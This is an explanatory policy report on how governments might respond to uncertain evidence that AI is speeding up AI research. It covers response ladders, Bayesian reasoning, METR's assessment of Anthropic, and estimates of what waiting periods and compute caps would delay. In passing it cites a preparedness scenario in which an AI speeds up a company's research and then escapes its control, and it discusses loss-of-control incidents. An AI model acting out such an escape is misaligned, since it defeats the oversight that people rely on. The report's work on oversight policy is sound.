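# How strongly governments should respond to uncertain evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

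## The decision a government faces when AI may be speeding up AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies increasingly use their own AI systems to build the next ones. The systems write and run code, repair the software that researchers rely on and carry out experiments, while people still set the research priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, calls this delegation of research and development (R&D) "AI R&D automation". If AI systems one day did all of the work without people, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. Some experts expect AI progress to speed up sharply as automation spreads, and others expect it to level off. Governments may have to decide what to do while experts still disagree.

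*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper divides AI research roughly into engineering, such as writing and debugging the code for an experiment, and science, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas deserve computing time. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering. One company employee there was using AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Automation has gone much further since. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, that AI systems completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision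 in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

### Why progress might feed on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage with some scepticism.

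The modern argument can start from much less capable systems. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI adds to the research workforce, since a company can run many copies of it at once, and the larger workforce then produces better AI. The loop can move quickly when the improvements are in software. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

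When AI does AI research, whether progress accelerates depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, and every doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run on the same chips. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time and progress stays steady. If it takes one and a half times as much work, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much work, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows.

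Chan and colleagues express this balance as a number, the returns to research effort (*r*), which is above 1 when progress accelerates and below 1 when it fades. They cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. With *r* in that range and no other obstacle, the pace of progress after full automation would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also ties the tipping point to the balance between research gains and growing difficulty, not to any particular level of intelligence. A government therefore cannot just wait for a model to reach a certain score on a capability test.

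"No other obstacle" is a large assumption, though. Experiments need computing power, and a long training run can take three months or more however good the researchers are. Some tasks may also resist automation. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only twice as fast.

Toner and colleagues found that people at the workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of the process in mind:

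- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, and the gains compound.
- **Fizzle:** automation keeps rising, but the results are too small to sustain the loop and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the whole. The name comes from a rule in computer science about bottlenecks.
- **Expanding pie:** further progress keeps calling for new kinds of human contribution.

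A rising share of AI-written code fits all of these pictures, at least for a while.

A government should worry specifically about *dangerous acceleration*, which is progress that AI itself drives and that is fast enough to outrun safeguards. It could leave people with too little time to build defences and too little understanding of the research to notice when something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues illustrate the timing problem with viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to people one at a time. *Acceleration evidence* is any observation that bears on whether AI is speeding up AI research and the growth of AI capabilities. One example, which Salvaggio reports, is the evaluator METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have lately improved about twice as fast as before.

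### A ladder of measures

Slowing AI research means delaying or losing some of its benefits, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says include economic growth and new cures. A government whose only tool was a halt would have to be very sure before using it, and by then it might be too late. It could also overreact. IFP warns that if serious risks appear and nobody has prepared, public pressure could lead to crude measures, and it points to a proposed ban on AI data centres. A government can reasonably take milder measures on weaker evidence.

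A *response ladder* is a set of measures, called *rungs*, ordered from least to most intrusive. The ladder below is an illustration, and no government has enacted it as a scheme.

1. **Mandatory reporting of acceleration indicators.** Companies regularly tell the government such things as what fraction of research contributions comes from AI and how fast their training methods are becoming more efficient.
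2. **Embedded outside evaluators.** Government staff or accredited auditors work inside the companies, much as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.
3. **A waiting period.** For a fixed time after training a new model, a company may not use it to improve future models.
4. **A cap on computing power for automated AI research.** The research continues, but only on a limited quantity of chips.
5. **A halt to automated AI research.** Companies may still sell their existing models, and people may still do research.

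Reporting and evaluators mainly produce information, whereas a waiting period, a cap or a halt slows research down. The measures also depend on one another. For example, a cap is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can see how it uses its chips. A government could skip weaker measures in an emergency, and it could also return to them later.

Most of these rungs resemble measures in published proposals. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reporting, third parties inside companies, limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads. They want governments to prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow. IFP proposes an "if-then" arrangement. If a preset threshold is crossed, companies would move staff and chips out of the riskiest automated research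 and into safety work or new applications. IFP does not argue that today's automation justifies this shift. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends emergency drills and plans with explicit "triggers". In one of its scenarios, an AI speeds up a company's research tenfold and then escapes the company's control.

Choosing the trigger for a measure is harder than choosing the measure itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a trigger from OpenAI's safety framework. The "Critical" level applies if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that relied on the speed test alone would therefore have several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed before the level applied.

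In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use a different measure. They consider most of a laboratory's research automated once working without AI would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the engineers and researchers. They describe their thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when to begin an emergency response to people losing control of an AI system.

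Existing incident rules could also miss dangerous acceleration until it had done damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the European Union's AI Act and California's main AI safety law mostly don't require a company to report until harm has happened. They propose escalating a few kinds of event before any harm occurs, just as a country must already notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox.

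### Acting or waiting

For any one rung, the government either takes the measure now or waits, and dangerous acceleration either is under way or is not.

| | Dangerous acceleration is under way | Dangerous acceleration is not under way |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | The measure may prevent or reduce serious harm, at the price of some delay and expense. | **False alarm:** the country bears the cost of the measure without facing the danger. |
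| **Wait** | **Missed warning:** research continues without the measure, and the harm may be greater or harder to reverse. | The country avoids a needless cost. |

The table simplifies the choice. Acting does not guarantee safety, since a waiting period could turn out to be too short or a company could evade a cap. A government that waits can often act later, though perhaps less effectively. A false alarm does not show that acting was foolish, just as buying fire insurance is not a mistake if there is no fire. A government that acts on a one-in-four chance of disaster should expect a false alarm three times out of four. How much each column matters also depends on the rung. A year of unnecessary reporting is a nuisance, and the reports may be useful for something else, whereas an unnecessary year-long halt would hold up a great deal of research.

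### How one piece of evidence should change the odds

Officials cannot know which column applies, but they can estimate the probability of each and revise it as evidence arrives. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before they take a piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

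In an invented example, an official starts with a 10% probability that dangerous acceleration is under way. A company then reports a sudden jump in the efficiency of its training methods. The official thinks such a report would have a 60% chance of appearing if dangerous acceleration were under way and a 20% chance if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. In 1,000 such situations, dangerous acceleration would be under way in 100, and 60 of those would produce the report. It would be absent in the other 900, and 180 of those would also produce the report. Dangerous acceleration would therefore be under way in 60 of the 240 situations that produce a report, so the posterior probability is 25%.

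The same calculation is quicker with odds. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 1 to 3, so evidence that is three times as likely if the worrying hypothesis is true as if it is false can still leave that hypothesis probably false. A second report of equal strength would bring the odds to 1 to 1 if it were independent of the first, but not if both relied on the same company's data.

What officials conclude from new evidence depends heavily on their starting estimate. With the same likelihood ratio of 3, an official who began at 1% ends at about 3%, and one who began at 30% ends at about 56%. People also disagree about the ratio itself. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the dispute between those who expect rapid acceleration and those who expect a plateau, because both sides can explain away observations that don't fit their view. If AI starts doing more of the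 coding, people who expect acceleration will take it as a sign that the feedback loop is speeding up, while people who expect a plateau already thought coding would be easy to automate and will see a bottleneck getting closer. For the second group the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the news should barely change their estimate.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, calls the government's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may introduce measures that turn out to be unnecessary, ineffective or even harmful, and that can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report, which draws on work published before December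 2025, found "minimal empirical understanding" of the feedback loop created by automating AI research. Companies and outside evaluators have since released much more evidence, but not enough to settle the debate.

Waiting for clearer evidence is riskier if AI research is speeding up, because more happens during the delay. If research is running at ten times its old pace, a one-year inquiry lets ten years' worth of progress go by. Waiting also may not produce the evidence. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world.

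An early halt to automated research would cut off the evidence that could have shown whether the halt was necessary, so its supporters and opponents might never find out who was right. Requiring reports doesn't have this drawback, and a government can defend it on much weaker evidence. But someone must still decide when to move from reports to a waiting period, and that decision raises the same dilemma.

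### What evidence can settle and what it cannot

Several parts of the choice are questions of fact, even where nobody yet knows the answer. They include how likely dangerous acceleration is, how strongly a given observation points to it, how much harm each level of response would prevent, what that response would delay, and whether companies abroad would carry on regardless. Better measurement or more time could bring people closer to agreement on all of these.

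Other parts are value judgements. No data set can determine how many years of delay to new medicines are acceptable in exchange for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe, or how much the interests of people alive now should count against those of later generations. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed scheme could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. How likely that is may be a factual question, but how much of that risk a society should accept for the sake of safety is a value judgement. Calling something "dangerous" also requires a judgement about how far safeguards may fall behind before the gap is intolerable.

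Officials may disagree about the probability that AI is speeding up AI research or about how to respond, and it helps to know which. Two officials who both put the probability at 25% can still disagree about a cap on computing power, because one of them is more concerned about the delay it would cause. An official who puts the probability at 5% and another who puts it at 50% might both sign an order for mandatory reporting.

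## What the evidence of acceleration shows and how far it can be trusted

The most detailed evidence of acceleration so far comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and how staff use AI. Some of the scores came from unreleased models, though METR did not try those models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

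Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

### How METR measured the pace

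The research group Epoch AI designed an index that combines many test results into a single capability score, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

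The estimate also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR considered that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make 1.9 too high, and that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do, which could make 1.4 too low. The tests are also becoming less useful for measuring progress, because the best models already get most of the answers right.

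METR guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the current speed-up. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

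*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR did not find that AI was improving itself without people. Researchers described only "signs of life" of AI independently making major contributions to the most important parts of training.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its main conclusions and tell readers where those conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

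Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. The concern is reasonable, and a government worried about dangerous acceleration should share it. Unfortunately, it will also apply to much of the best evidence in future, since a precise account of how AI speeds up research helps anyone who wants to do the same.

Redaction weakens the evidence for outsiders because they see METR's verdict without most of the data behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden data would have a 60% chance of appearing if AI were greatly speeding up research and a 10% chance if it were not. For METR, which sees the data, the likelihood ratio is 6. If a reader thinks there is a one-in-four chance that METR would have reached the same verdict whatever the data showed, the verdict has a 70% chance of appearing if AI is greatly speeding up research and about a 33% chance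 if it is not. The likelihood ratio for that reader is only about 2.2. Even modest doubt about METR's judgment makes strong evidence much weaker.

Readers have some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. However, METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

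Full disclosure might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too. Still, officials could examine the evidence confidentially, so that Anthropic's rivals wouldn't see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to subpoena the company.

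### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

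In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short" of such a doubling. In its public report in August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a confidential version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

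In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

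The company's position changed quickly in November. It first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a technical document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

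A threshold that includes expected progress can give an earlier warning than one that requires months of observed progress. But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations, especially when the company also holds the evidence for them. No one can reliably tell 1.97 from 2 with measurements this rough either, so Anthropic had a lot of discretion over when to make the declaration.

METR's estimate and the policy's threshold also use different baselines. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as METR's baseline but less than twice as fast as the policy's.

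### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues in three steps that a doubled pace implies a much larger effect on researchers.

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Capabilities improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If computing power keeps supplying its usual half and total progress doubles, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally supply two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for further uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
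2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra represents this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies inputs together after raising each to a power. With equal weights, research output is the square root of labour times computing power for experiments. If that computing power stays on its old path, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
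3. **From starting to keeping up.** Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. Several months into the speed-up, the required effect on labour would be higher still, at perhaps ten times.

The tenfold figure refers to how fast researchers work, not how many there are. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world.

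Cotra squares the starting figure, so any error in it grows. With METR's 1.4 in place of 2, and an even split between algorithms and computing power, algorithms would be improving 1.8 times as fast, and the required labour uplift before the third step would be about 3.2 instead of 9.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that Anthropic's computing power for experiments stayed on its old path. If it had doubled relative to that path, the required labour would fall from nine times to four and a half. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that something like this probably happened, because companies have a strong incentive to give researchers more computing power when they become more productive. On this view, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half. METR's finding about training doesn't rule this out, since companies also use computing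 power for experiments. However, Tadepalli infers the increase from incentives, not from a record of what Anthropic did.

Cotra finds some support in informal polls of Anthropic staff, who said on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as in an earlier METR experiment where software developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. A real gain in speed can also exceed the gain in value, because people may spend time on tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before, as METR (2026) explains in a survey of AI users.

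### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic reported that each contributor added eight times as much code per day to its projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, asked how much more research this implied, since coding is only part of a researcher's job.

Kwa's simplest model is again a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

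Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa puts it at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa used a more general formula to test whether the estimate holds if coding can't substitute for the rest of the job, and the answer hardly changed. If other work is a bottleneck, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI made them about 23 times faster at it. The time this freed would still raise their research output by about 2.75 times. Kwa also allowed for the possibility that AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, which lowered the range to 2.3–2.7. The final estimate was around 2.5.

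The line count is less reliable than the formula. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and in METR's earlier experiment developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's range to roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also produce code that is barely useful, or write more code because they enjoy it. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought a doubling of researcher output was plausible but objected to concluding so much from one metric. If AI code takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same job and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8, which implies an uplift of about 1.6 in Kwa's simplest model. But Kwa may also have underestimated the uplift, because the calculation assumes AI helps only with code.

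When individual researchers get faster, the whole company speeds up by less. With weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, which Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's central estimate for the spring and Cotra's for October differ by a factor of four. Better AI models and Kwa's narrower focus on coding may explain some of the gap, but the choice of estimation model clearly matters a great deal.

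### Three explanations for the same data

If the acceleration is real, it could take any of three forms. The table shows how much progress each would produce in the year after October 2026, measured in years of progress at the old pace. The figures are illustrative, and the last row assumes that the pace doubles again over the year.

| Hypothesis | What would be happening | After six months | After a year |
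|---|---|---|---|
| **Temporary speed-up** | A one-off change raised the scores, and the old pace returns. | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Lasting faster pace** | Research continues at twice its old speed but gets no faster. | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Self-sustaining acceleration** | Better AI keeps making research faster. | 1.2 | 2.9 |

A temporary speed-up could come from a new training method. *METR Time Horizons* attributes faster progress to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On this view, progress should slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. METR had already noticed a possible speed-up in 2024, when AI did much less of the research, though it had only six data points. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete used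 to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. This change is equally consistent with a temporary speed-up and with the alternatives.

Anthropic's newer unreleased models continue the steeper climb in capabilities, which counts somewhat against a temporary jump. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at the company's public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and that the underlying pace never changed. The unreleased models do little to distinguish a lasting faster pace from self-sustaining acceleration. If Cotra is right that improvements keep getting harder to find, even a constant doubled pace requires AI to help more and more.

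Those two hypotheses would also be hard to tell apart at first. In the table, the average pace over the first six months is about 2.4 times the old one under self-sustaining acceleration and 2.0 times under a lasting faster pace. Both figures lie inside METR's interval for the present pace. A statistical alarm such as Epoch AI's acceleration detector has to detect differences of this size.

Acceleration in AI research is most obviously dangerous if it sustains itself. A lasting doubling of research speed might also be dangerous if the people building safeguards can't double their own speed. A temporary speed-up probably wouldn't be, unless it pushed capabilities past some dangerous point before it faded.

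### Why more data may not settle the argument

METR's finding is much stronger evidence that progress has sped up than that this speed-up will cause further acceleration. The next table illustrates this with a hypothetical example, which also includes the possibility that the apparent speed-up is a measurement artifact.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of METR's finding if true | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
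| No real speed-up | 40% | 10% | 11% |
| Temporary speed-up | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| Lasting faster pace | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 10% | 60% | 16% |

The finding nearly rules out the "nothing has changed" explanation, but it raises the probability of self-sustaining acceleration only from 10% to 16%. Most of the probability it loses moves to the two milder explanations. If an official was already certain that progress had sped up, and started with 45% on each milder explanation and 10% on self-sustaining acceleration, the same finding would raise that 10% only to about 11%.

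A likelihood ratio therefore depends on what a person thinks the alternatives are, as well as on the evidence. This helps explain some of the reactions to METR's report. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz made only minor updates because he had already expected something similar. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

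It also helps explain the stalemate that Toner and colleagues described between people who expect rapid acceleration and people who expect a plateau. Both groups expect AI to write more code and score higher on tests in the near term, so repeating such measurements every month would add very little, however accurate they became.

Officials could instead look for observations that the two groups would predict differently. They could ask whether each new model speeds up researchers by more than the last one did, how much more work each algorithmic improvement now takes, and what happens to the pace of research when computing power for experiments stops growing. They could also ask both groups to record their predictions before the results arrive, which would make it harder to explain away a surprise. Much of the relevant data would be the kind that Anthropic redacted, so a government would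 probably have to require companies to provide it.

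## What each measure would delay and what it would cost

A government can't sensibly choose between a waiting period and a halt until it knows how much time each would gain. The most detailed estimates respond to proposals by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up.

Amodei followed this on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would, among other things, make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own as an experiment. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January.

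### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has built a computer model of how AI might automate research. Eli Lifland, who works there, used the model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) to estimate the effect of the waiting periods and the pretraining delay. Gould and Bostock used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Larsen and Dean made a rough estimate for a cap on computing power in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

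| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
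| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap of 15% on the share of computing power used to improve capabilities | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

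Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty around them.

Gould and Bostock explain that during a waiting period, the company continues its research with the best model it has already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model makes research 50% faster than the last. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days. Repeated for six new models, the loss would total 120 days. If each new model made research only 10% faster, the company would lose five or six days per model.

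A waiting period slows research less when AI contributes less to it, so it does less harm if the evidence turns out to be a false alarm. A cap on computing power slows research whether people or AI systems are doing it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström did a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), multiplying 14 days by six further generations of models to get 84 days. This assumes no progress during the wait, which Häggström considered generous to Anthropic. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of Häggström's.

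The pretraining delay gains so little time because the company's other research continues. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the six weeks. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two to three days if the next model arrives weeks late but the research behind later models hardly slows. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

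Larsen and Dean's cap has a larger effect because it takes away most of researchers' computing power. In one of their examples, the share used to improve capabilities falls from 64% to 19%. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project judged caps about as good as restrictions on using new models for research, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and the restrictions have more effect in the long run.

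Reporting and outside evaluators would hardly delay AI progress by themselves. A halt would delay it for about as long as the halt lasts, minus any time companies make up afterwards.

### How far to trust the estimates

Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both analyses rest on the same takeoff model. Several assumptions drive the results:

- The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous.
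- The model that researchers may still use is nearly as good as the one they must wait for.
- Computing power grows along a fixed path, whatever happens to AI progress.
- AI quickly gets better at "research taste", which means judging what experiments to run and what the results are worth.

ronbodkin (2026), a forum author, tested the last of these in *AI Takeoff* by assuming that AI improves rapidly at predicting which small experiments will also work at scale, but only slowly at judging whether a better test score reflects anything useful. This assumption moved the expected automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month shift is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait.

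The takeoff model also did not predict the current speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of this below 4%. They reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

The ranking of the measures by delay is more reliable than the estimates of how long each delay would last. Unlike a strict cap, a short wait leaves most research untouched, so the cap should cause a longer delay under almost any plausible model.

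### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei thinks of AI's role in research as a spectrum. At one end is routine work that companies have used AI for for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other is full recursive self-improvement, which he considers dangerous and perhaps possible soon. A waiting period draws a line between the two. Companies could still train new models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports his view that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

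Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the safety claim without really arguing for it.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. A pause would allow time to negotiate one and would show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, American companies would resume development, but as slowly as they could without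 losing.

The main disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make AI behave as intended. Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals wouldn't delay AI even that long. Amodei also says that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), so a delay of a year or two might use up the American lead.

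But China would probably slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

### What restriction costs

The most direct harm from slowing AI is that its benefits would arrive later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. If he is right about the cures, a delay of months would mean more deaths. A cap would at least free some computing power for existing products; in Larsen and Dean's example, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

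A long halt might do damage that lasts after it ends. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns against stopping and then resuming from a worse position. Another forum author, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably end the boom and make it hard to restart. This is a conjecture about markets, and it applies much less to a 60-day wait during which companies can still sell their products.

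Restrictions can also slow safety research, since safety researchers use AI too and need capable models to study. Safety and security staff may still use the new model during Anthropic's 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A halt without such an exception would stop useful work along with dangerous work, though safety researchers could still learn a lot from existing models, which Amodei describes as "an almost endless gold mine" of insight.

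Rivals may gain ground during a delay. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A law that covered every American company would remove much of the pressure from domestic rivals, but not the pressure from foreign ones.

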